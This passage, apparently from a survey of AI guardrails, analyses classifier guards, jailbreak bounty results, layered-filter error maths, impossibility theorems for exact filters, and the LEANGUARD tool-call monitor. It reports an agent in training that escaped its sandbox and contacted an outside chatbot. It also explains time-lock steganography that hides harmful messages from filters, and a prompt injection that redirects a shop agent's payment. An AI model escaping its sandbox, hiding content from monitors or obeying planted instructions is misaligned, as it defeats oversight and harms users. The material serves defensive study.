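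Anthropic also changed the tests from the cascade onwards. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with their grading lists, and offered larger rewards for attacks that answered every question. These changes probably made the testers more effective, in which case the table understates the improvement. But the new questions could also have raised or lowered the rates by being easier or harder than the old ones.

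The final system did slightly worse on refusals than the two designs before it, refusing about 140 more queries per million than the cascade. The measurements come from different periods and partly from different guarded models, so some of this difference may reflect changes in what people asked.

Anthropic built the guards, wrote the rules, chose the questions and ran the bounty programme that produced these failure rates. Its testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The one serious failure took 30 hours to find, and no attack got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

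Such a result depends on who does the testing. Testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the earlier cascade either, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* also reports that a bounty programme for the 2025 guards found one.

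The results also apply only to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A pharmacy could copy the design, but it would have to train the probe and classifier on its own policy and measure their errors again.

### Two refusal rates for one design

In the table, the older pair of guards refused 0.073% of queries. A year earlier, Sharma and colleagues had reported 0.38% for the same basic design, about five times as much, but the two figures come from different versions of the guards and measure different things.

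The 0.38% is the increase in refused conversations when the chemical-weapons guards were added to the model. Sharma and colleagues had set the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible while raising the false-positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. The limit for single-turn conversations was 5%.

The 0.073% is the share of live queries that a later version refused in its first week of deployment. Its rules covered all four kinds of weapon, and Cunningham and colleagues set its thresholds to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat. The tighter limit is probably the main reason for the lower rate. Counting by query instead of by conversation may also lower it, since a guard has more chances to refuse in a conversation with several queries.

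The 2026 system's 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' own table. They compare it with the earlier 0.38%, which makes the improvement look nearly eightfold.

### Layers with different holes

A common argument for using several guardrails comes from the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason used to explain accidents. Each safeguard is like a slice of cheese with holes in it, and a stack of slices lets something through only where the holes line up.

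Shamsujjoha and colleagues at Data61 base a guardrail architecture on this picture. They argue that most existing work relies on a single layer around one component, such as the prompt or the output, so a failure there can reach the final result. Their layers differ in the quality they protect, such as privacy or security; the stage at which they act, from the prompt through intermediate results to the final result; and the part of the agent they cover, such as its goals, plans or tools. At the pharmacy, one layer could protect privacy by checking retrieved records, and another could protect safety by checking doses in the finished reply. The architecture comes from a literature review, so it doesn't show how much protection each extra layer adds.

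That depends on how often the layers miss the same things. The probability that two layers both miss a forbidden output is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed).

If each layer misses 10% and their errors are independent, the second factor is also 10% and together they miss 1%. If they miss exactly the same outputs, the second factor is 100% and together they miss 10%, so the second layer adds nothing. For cases in between, let *m* be the miss rate of each layer and *ρ* the correlation between their misses. Then

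P(both miss) = *m*² + *ρ* · *m*(1 − *m*).

| Correlation *ρ* | Both layers miss | Missed out of 1,000 dangerous drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 nearly triples the number of missed drafts.

The arithmetic assumes that either layer can block a draft by itself, which also increases false positives. If each layer wrongly blocks 15 of the pharmacy's 3,000 daily replies, the two together could wrongly block as many as 30. In a cascade, a check that uses little compute runs first, and a more compute-intensive check can block only the exchanges that the first one flags. This reduces compute and false positives, but a harmful exchange that the first check misses never reaches the second.

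Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of adding guardrail layers in sequence, each able to block an attack. About 14% of a sample of attacks from their 2025 tests succeeded against a model with safety training alone. Adding a guard on prompts cut this to 2%, and adding a guard on outputs as well cut it to 0.5%. The output guard stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the safety training and the prompt guard. Without a figure for the output guard alone, we can't tell whether its misses were independent of the prompt guard's.

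Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 work has more direct evidence. They compared how a probe and two separate classifiers of different sizes scored the recorded weapons attacks, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 when two guards rank all the cases in the same order of suspicion and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The larger classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's.

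Combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. This suggests that the probe picked up something the classifiers missed, and that its lower agreement with them wasn't just due to noisier scores. It did so even though all three learned from the same kind of data and the probe's training labels came from a third classifier. The probe may make different mistakes because it reads the guarded model's internal activations, while a separate classifier reads only the text.

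The result supports combining layers built in different ways, but it covers only one probe and two classifiers on one subject. The correlation was lower, but nothing suggests that it was zero, so multiplying the miss rates would still underestimate how often both layers miss. Attackers who can keep trying will also look for the cases that both layers miss, however rare those are in ordinary traffic.

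For the pharmacy, a table of maximum doses and a guard model should miss fewer of the same errors than two guard models built from the same language model. This advantage shrinks if both layers depend on the same component. If a language model extracts the dose from the draft and passes it to both the table and the guard, a single misreading can cause both checks to fail.

### Protections that don't check text

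OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, names four kinds of protective layer: model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Alignment means getting the model to behave as its developers intend, and sandboxing limits what it can reach. Blocking safeguards judge users' requests and the model's actions and stop dangerous ones, so guardrails belong in this group. Monitoring looks for unusual behaviour so that people or software can investigate and intervene. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives a fuller account in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

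OpenAI relies on different protections at different stages. During research, when a model's alignment is still uncertain, it depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. Once employees use the model in their normal work, the model can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so a sandbox can no longer be the main protection, and OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. It also asks employees who use its coding tool to turn on a guardrail that checks actions and returns risky ones to the user. After public release, it also investigates past use.

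In an incident on 20 September 2026, monitoring made up for the failure of a sandbox. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training got around its sandbox through a faulty network setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and doesn't claim its sandboxes are impossible to breach.

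OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, which is quick for shutting down a large training job. But a chatbot writing 50 tokens a second would produce 1,750 tokens in that time, and the pharmacy's customer would have her answer long before then. An output filter has to act faster and with less information.

An exchange classifier judges one conversation at a time. Investigators can combine evidence from several accounts, which 日本時事新聞 lists as an advantage of checking after release. Combining evidence matters for adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's outputs without permission. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a model trained on many harmless answers about coding and defensive security may also learn skills that are useful for attacks. Each answer could pass even a perfect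 exchange classifier, because no conversation breaks the policy.

OpenAI's defence against distillation combines classifiers with model training, adversarial testing, API restrictions and investigations of coordinated attempts. In one internal test, automated attackers tried to recover the hidden reasoning behind a model's earlier answer. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Both the model and its safeguards had changed, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from the classifiers.

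## What an output guardrail can guarantee

Every filter described so far makes mistakes, though developers have often reduced them. In a November 2026 preprint, Amer and colleagues ask whether better engineering could ever eliminate the mistakes completely. They conclude that a perfect guard is possible for some policies but not for others.

### When a perfect guard exists

A policy is a set *B* of forbidden outputs, and an exact guard blocks every output in *B* and passes all others. Outputs are strings (finite sequences of characters), and a guard must always finish and return a verdict.

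A policy is decidable if some program can take any string, always finish, and correctly report whether the string is in *B*. Finishing matters because a program that stops only when it finds a violation may run forever on a permitted string, and nobody waiting for the answer could tell whether it was about to stop.

The theorem applies to a model that can produce any finite string, given the right prompt. An exact guard exists for such a model if and only if the policy is decidable.

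One half of the proof is short. If a program decides the policy, developers can use that program as the guard.

For the other half, suppose that somebody has an exact guard and wants to know whether a string *w* is forbidden. They can find out in three steps:

1. List every pair of a prompt and a set of random choices the model could make, in a fixed order, and run the model on each pair.
2. Stop when the model produces *w*, and note the prompt *u*. This must happen eventually, because the model can produce every string.
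3. Run the guard on *u* and *w*. Since *w* is a possible output for *u*, an exact guard gives the right verdict.

These steps always finish, so together they decide the policy. An undecidable policy therefore can't have an exact guard. (The search could take longer than the age of the universe, but the proof only needs it to end.)

The theorem also implies that every guard for an undecidable policy gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs. If a guard were wrong on only 40 outputs, a program could run the guard, correct those 40 verdicts, and so decide the policy, which is impossible. The same argument rules out any other finite number. If a guard never passes a forbidden output, all of its mistakes are permitted outputs that it blocks.

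Amer and colleagues acknowledge that several of their results are close to known theorems. Their main contribution is to state exactly where the boundary lies for guardrails.

### Wording, arithmetic and programs

A ban on specific phrases or patterns is decidable, because a simple program can read the text once and report whether any of them occurs.

A policy on truth can be undecidable. One example is a policy that forbids all false statements about the addition and multiplication of whole numbers and allows all true ones. If a guard could enforce this policy exactly, a program could list all the true statements by running every such statement through the guard and keeping those that passed. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce this list.

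A guardrail can still check some facts and numbers. Statements that involve only addition are decidable, and so is any comparison of two given numbers, such as the pharmacy's check that twelve is more than eight.

Policies on what programs do are often undecidable too. Suppose a policy forbids any program that would ever delete a file. Any program *Q* can be built into a new program that runs *Q* without touching any files, then deletes a file if *Q* finishes. The policy forbids the new program exactly when *Q* finishes, so a guard that always judged such programs correctly could be used to determine whether any given program finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can solve it.

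Rice's theorem extends this argument to other kinds of behaviour. Amer and colleagues adapt it to show that a policy is undecidable if it depends only on programs' actions and permits some programs but forbids others. A time limit can make such a policy decidable. For example, to check whether a program deletes a file within its first million steps, a guard can run the program in a sandbox for that many steps.

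They prove a similar result about messages that lead a recipient to do harm, but the proof assumes a recipient that carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. As they point out, it isn't a theorem about persuasion, so it doesn't show whether a guard could predict what the pharmacy's customers will do after reading a reply.

### Using a foundation model as the guard

A guard model is a program, so the theorem applies to it whatever its size or training. A better model may make fewer mistakes on the outputs people actually see, but it can't judge every output correctly if the policy is undecidable. Adding a second model to check the first doesn't remove this limit, because the two together are also a program.

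Some guard models are randomised, so they can give different verdicts on the same input. Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy, every randomised guard is wrong with a probability of at least one half on at least one output. Running the guard many times and taking the majority verdict doesn't fix the error on that output.

They also show that if a policy forbids infinitely many strings, no program can always determine from a guard's code whether it blocks all of them. People can still prove that particular guards do, such as one that blocks everything.

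### Limits of the theorem

Real models have a maximum output length, so they can't produce every finite string. If the pharmacy's replies are limited to 300 tokens, there are finitely many possible replies. Any finite set of forbidden strings is decidable because a program could store the whole set, so an exact guard exists and the theorem doesn't apply.

Nobody could build an exact guard by listing outputs, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>1,410</sup> sequences of 300 tokens. For an undecidable policy, no general method produces a correct guard for every maximum length. But the theorem doesn't rule out a short, fast and exact guard for a particular policy and length limit, so it is a much weaker result about real chatbots than the title *No Perfect Guardrail* suggests.

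The theorem also sets no minimum average error. It concerns the number of strings a guard misjudges, and infinitely many mistakes may all fall on strings that almost never occur. Amer and colleagues show this by choosing, for any pattern of use, a finite set of outputs that accounts for, say, more than 99.9% of what the model writes. A guard that passes the permitted outputs in this set and blocks everything else never passes a forbidden output, and it blocks permitted ones less than 0.1% of the time. In practice, someone would have to judge every output in the set, which is infeasible for a chatbot that rarely repeats itself word for word.

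A low average error is less reassuring when attackers can choose what to ask for. Suppose a share *α* of uses come from attackers, who get a forbidden output past the guard with probability *σ*, and each success costs at least *λ*. The expected loss per use is then at least

*α* × *σ* × *λ*.

If one use in 10,000 is an attack, half of the attacks succeed, and each success costs £10,000, then the expected loss is at least 50p per use, even if the guard is rarely wrong on average. The same applies to decidable policies.

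Finally, an exact guard can enforce a bad policy. If the pharmacy's policy only limits the dose of each product, even an exact guard would pass the combination of painkiller and cold remedy that the pharmacy's dose table can miss. Amer and colleagues argue that a safety assessment should also consider what a guard withholds, but their theorem doesn't show that the withheld outputs are valuable, since nearly all of them could be gibberish.

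They recommend rewriting a rule such as "the system must never output X", where X depends on meaning or effect, as a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated adversary. This is good advice, but the measured error rates of real filters support it at least as well as the theorem does.

### When the recipient can decode the output

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) had already used Rice's theorem to argue that no filter can reliably recognise every program with forbidden behaviour. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, so it adds an argument for outputs of limited length.

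Encoding a forbidden text doesn't make it harmless if the recipient can decode it, so a filter should block the encoded version too. But with a suitable code, any permitted text could encode a forbidden one. Without information about which codes the recipient can reverse, a filter can't rule this out for any output, so it has to forbid everything or nothing.

This is compatible with the finding that every policy on bounded outputs has an exact guard, because the two results define policies differently. Amer and colleagues define a policy as a fixed set of strings, whereas Glukhov and colleagues allow the same string to be forbidden for one recipient and permitted for another, depending on what each can decode.

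The argument assumes that the model can correctly apply any code a user describes. The researchers acknowledged that existing models might not manage this, although models with tools for running code could come closer. They also noted that the strict impossibility wouldn't apply to a filter that considers the input as well as the output. For example, an exchange classifier could detect and block a request to encode the answer, but it might miss some of these requests.

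Seeing the prompt is less useful when someone collects harmless pieces in separate conversations and combines them into something harmful, as with adversarial distillation. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with measures such as access controls and user monitoring. They also consider allowing only inputs and outputs approved in advance. The pharmacy could do this for questions about doses, but it would make a general chatbot much less useful.

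### When an exact filter would be too slow

A filter might be possible in principle but take far too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem using time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but slow to solve.

One such puzzle starts with a number *r* and asks for the result of squaring it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time:

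*r*<sup>2<sup>*t*</sup></sup> mod *n*.

Here *n* is the product of two secret primes. In a small example with *r* = 2, *n* = 77 and *t* = 10, the ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. The puzzle's creator knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. They divide 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then calculate 2<sup>4</sup> = 16. Cryptographers assume that when the primes are very large, nobody else can find the shortcut or speed up the squaring by using more computers.

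Ball and colleagues use these puzzles to hide information in ordinary-looking text. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among possible next words. Their modified model replaces some of those numbers with a puzzle and a message encrypted with the puzzle's solution as the key. The text reads like the original model's normal output. A program with access to the original model can recover the numbers from the text, but they look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle.

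The theorem on output filters shows that any language model can be modified to produce outputs that are harmful under some definition of harm, but that no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's outputs. The modified model takes about as long to run as the original, and the result holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

The result depends on a very unusual definition of harm. In the proof, an idealised judge called a harmfulness oracle scores the harm of the hidden message, which no efficient program could read. The oracle represents a text's effects in the world, which may be hard to predict. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so their theorem doesn't suggest that a recommendation of twelve tablets is hard to catch.

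They also prove that some models have no effective prompt filter that runs much faster than the model itself. They acknowledge that the models in this proof behave in a contrived way, but argue that flaws which first looked artificial have later led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. This is a good reason not to dismiss the result. But their conclusion that safety can't be achieved with filters that lack access to a model's internals is much broader than what they prove. The theorems show only that some models and definitions of harm defeat every efficient filter of this kind. The conclusion doesn't cover linear probes, because they read the model's activations, but nothing here shows that a probe would succeed.

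### Stopping actions instead of predicting them

Some policies on actions can be enforced exactly. Amer and colleagues define a monitor as a program that receives each action of a running program before the action takes effect and can stop the program at that point. A policy has an exact monitor if and only if an algorithm can decide whether the sequence of actions so far breaks the policy.

A ban on specified actions meets this condition. For example, a monitor can enforce a ban on deleting files by letting a program run and stopping it when its next action would delete a file. The monitor doesn't have to predict from the program's text whether it will ever delete a file, which no guard can do for every program. The monitor doesn't interfere with programs that never attempt a deletion.

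A monitor can enforce a rule exactly only if it has a definite list of forbidden actions, receives every action, and can stop any of them. The pharmacy could meet these conditions for its ban on altering prescriptions if the assistant can reach the prescription system only through tools that the pharmacy controls.

A monitor doesn't solve the problem of judging text. Sending a reply to a customer is also an action, but whether the policy permits it depends on the words in the reply. If the policy on those words is undecidable, no monitor can enforce it exactly. Similarly, writing a file is an ordinary action for a program, but it may do harm because of what the file contains.

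### LEANGUARD

*LEANGUARD* (November 2026) describes such a monitor for an AI agent. The monitor intercepts every tool call and checks it against a policy written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs.

In one example, a customer of an online shop wants to exchange an item, and an attacker has planted an instruction in a tool's output for the agent to charge the price difference to the attacker's gift card. LEANGUARD blocks the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange. The agent then asks the customer, who confirms the corrected call, and LEANGUARD allows it.

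A policy contains permits, requirements and forbids. LEANGUARD allows a call only if at least one permit covers it, all applicable requirements hold, no forbid applies and no check produces an error. Missing information therefore blocks a call. Rules can also refer to earlier events, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it.

LEANGUARD relies on trusted records, so a statement from the agent or in a planted note is not enough to establish that the customer has agreed. A confirmation applies to one exact action and works only once. If the agent changes the amount, it needs a new confirmation.

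The developers proved that LEANGUARD's decisions match a separate mathematical definition of the policy language for every possible history. A computer checks the proofs when it builds the policy, so LEANGUARD doesn't have to prove anything while the agent is running. If the records are accurate and every consequential tool call passes through LEANGUARD, the agent can't make a change that the Lean policy forbids.

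The developers tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, on 278 customer-service tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark. Without LEANGUARD, the agents made at least 33 changes that the Lean policy forbids. With it they made none, as expected from the proof. LEANGUARD stopped 1,702 calls across two versions. In one version, the agent received only a notice that the call hadn't run. In the other, it also received the violated rule and a hint.

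DTap, another benchmark, tests whether attackers can manipulate agents through direct requests or by planting instructions in material the agent reads. The table compares agents without a guard to agents given LEANGUARD's rules and hints.

| Measure | No guard | LEANGUARD with hints |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Harmless DTap tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| Direct DTap attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
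| Indirect DTap attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |

The difference on τ²-bench could be due to chance. The drop was clearer without the hints, when the success rate was 68.9%. With hints, the agents' completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower on retail tasks but slightly higher on airline and telecom tasks.

Much of the protection on DTap came from a policy that let agents read records but not change them. This blocked attacks, but also bookings, trades and other legitimate work. Telecom is a better test because its harmless tasks rarely required changing records. The success rate on those tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

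In all 289 attacks that still succeeded on DTap, LEANGUARD had allowed either no calls or only calls that read data. The harm was in the replies, such as a misreported bill or a manipulated diagnosis. In a group of customer-service and travel attacks judged only on the text of the reply, the success rate fell only from 41.0% to 30.2%. *LEANGUARD* doesn't claim to cover such harm, so the pharmacy would still need an output filter to catch bad advice.

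The proof also doesn't show that the policy is right. The developers drafted the Lean rules with a language model's help and corrected them by hand, and they included only the requirements that checks on tool calls could enforce. Two rules were stricter than the benchmark's policy, and 164 of the 1,702 blocked calls broke no other rule. When a language model judged the guarded agents' work against the original policy, it still found violations in 6.5% of τ²-bench tasks, compared with 9.7% without a guard. Some were the judge's mistakes, but others involved requirements missing from the Lean policy.

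Errors in the inputs are just as serious. In the τ²-bench experiments, a language model simulated the screen where customers confirm an action, and it sometimes recorded a confirmation incorrectly, so LEANGUARD applied its rules correctly to a false record. Faults in the software connecting LEANGUARD to the benchmark, mostly in how it handled prices, stopped 72 calls.

### Supervisory control from robotics

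Some policies concern how a conversation develops and are hard to express as rules on tool calls. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (May 2026) proposes using robot safety methods to control such conversations.

A robot often has a capable controller that suggests each movement and a separate supervisor that can change or replace the suggestion before the robot moves. The supervisor tries to keep the robot within a safe set of states. Applied to a chatbot, the state *s* includes the conversation so far, and an action *a* might be a reply or a tool call. Let *f* give the next state and *ξ* stand for anything uncertain, such as how the user reacts. An action is admissible if

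*f*(*s*, *a*, *ξ*) is in the safe set for every possible *ξ*.

If the system starts in the safe set and takes only admissible actions, it stays there. The robotics methods also include looking several steps ahead and switching to a simple fallback when the supervisor can't establish that an action is safe.

The paper's own system, the Grounded Observer, has one model that suggests replies and a separate observer that checks them against rules before the user sees them. Each rule has a tolerance. In one example, a user's frustration is high enough that the reply must score at least 0.50 for empathy. With a tolerance of 0.05, the observer accepts a reply that scores 0.47 and rejects one that scores 0.21. With a tolerance of 0.01, it rejects both. When the observer rejects a reply, the model must generate another, or the system uses a prepared one.

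The researchers used the system for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming difficult situations in schools. They say it gives no absolute formal guarantee, because it can only estimate the state of a conversation and social norms are hard to turn into measurable rules. An empathy score of 0.47 is much less reliable evidence than a customer number in a database. The definition of an admissible action also requires a list of every way a distressed person might react, which nobody can write.

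LEANGUARD and the Grounded Observer both check an action before it takes effect, but only LEANGUARD comes with a proof, which is possible because its rules apply to structured data. The Grounded Observer, a robotics proposal, is more useful for its fallback. If the pharmacy's dose check found a problem or was inconclusive, ordinary code could send the customer the pharmacy's prepared answer about dosage. The pharmacy could then guarantee what customers see in those cases, but not that the check will catch every dangerous reply.
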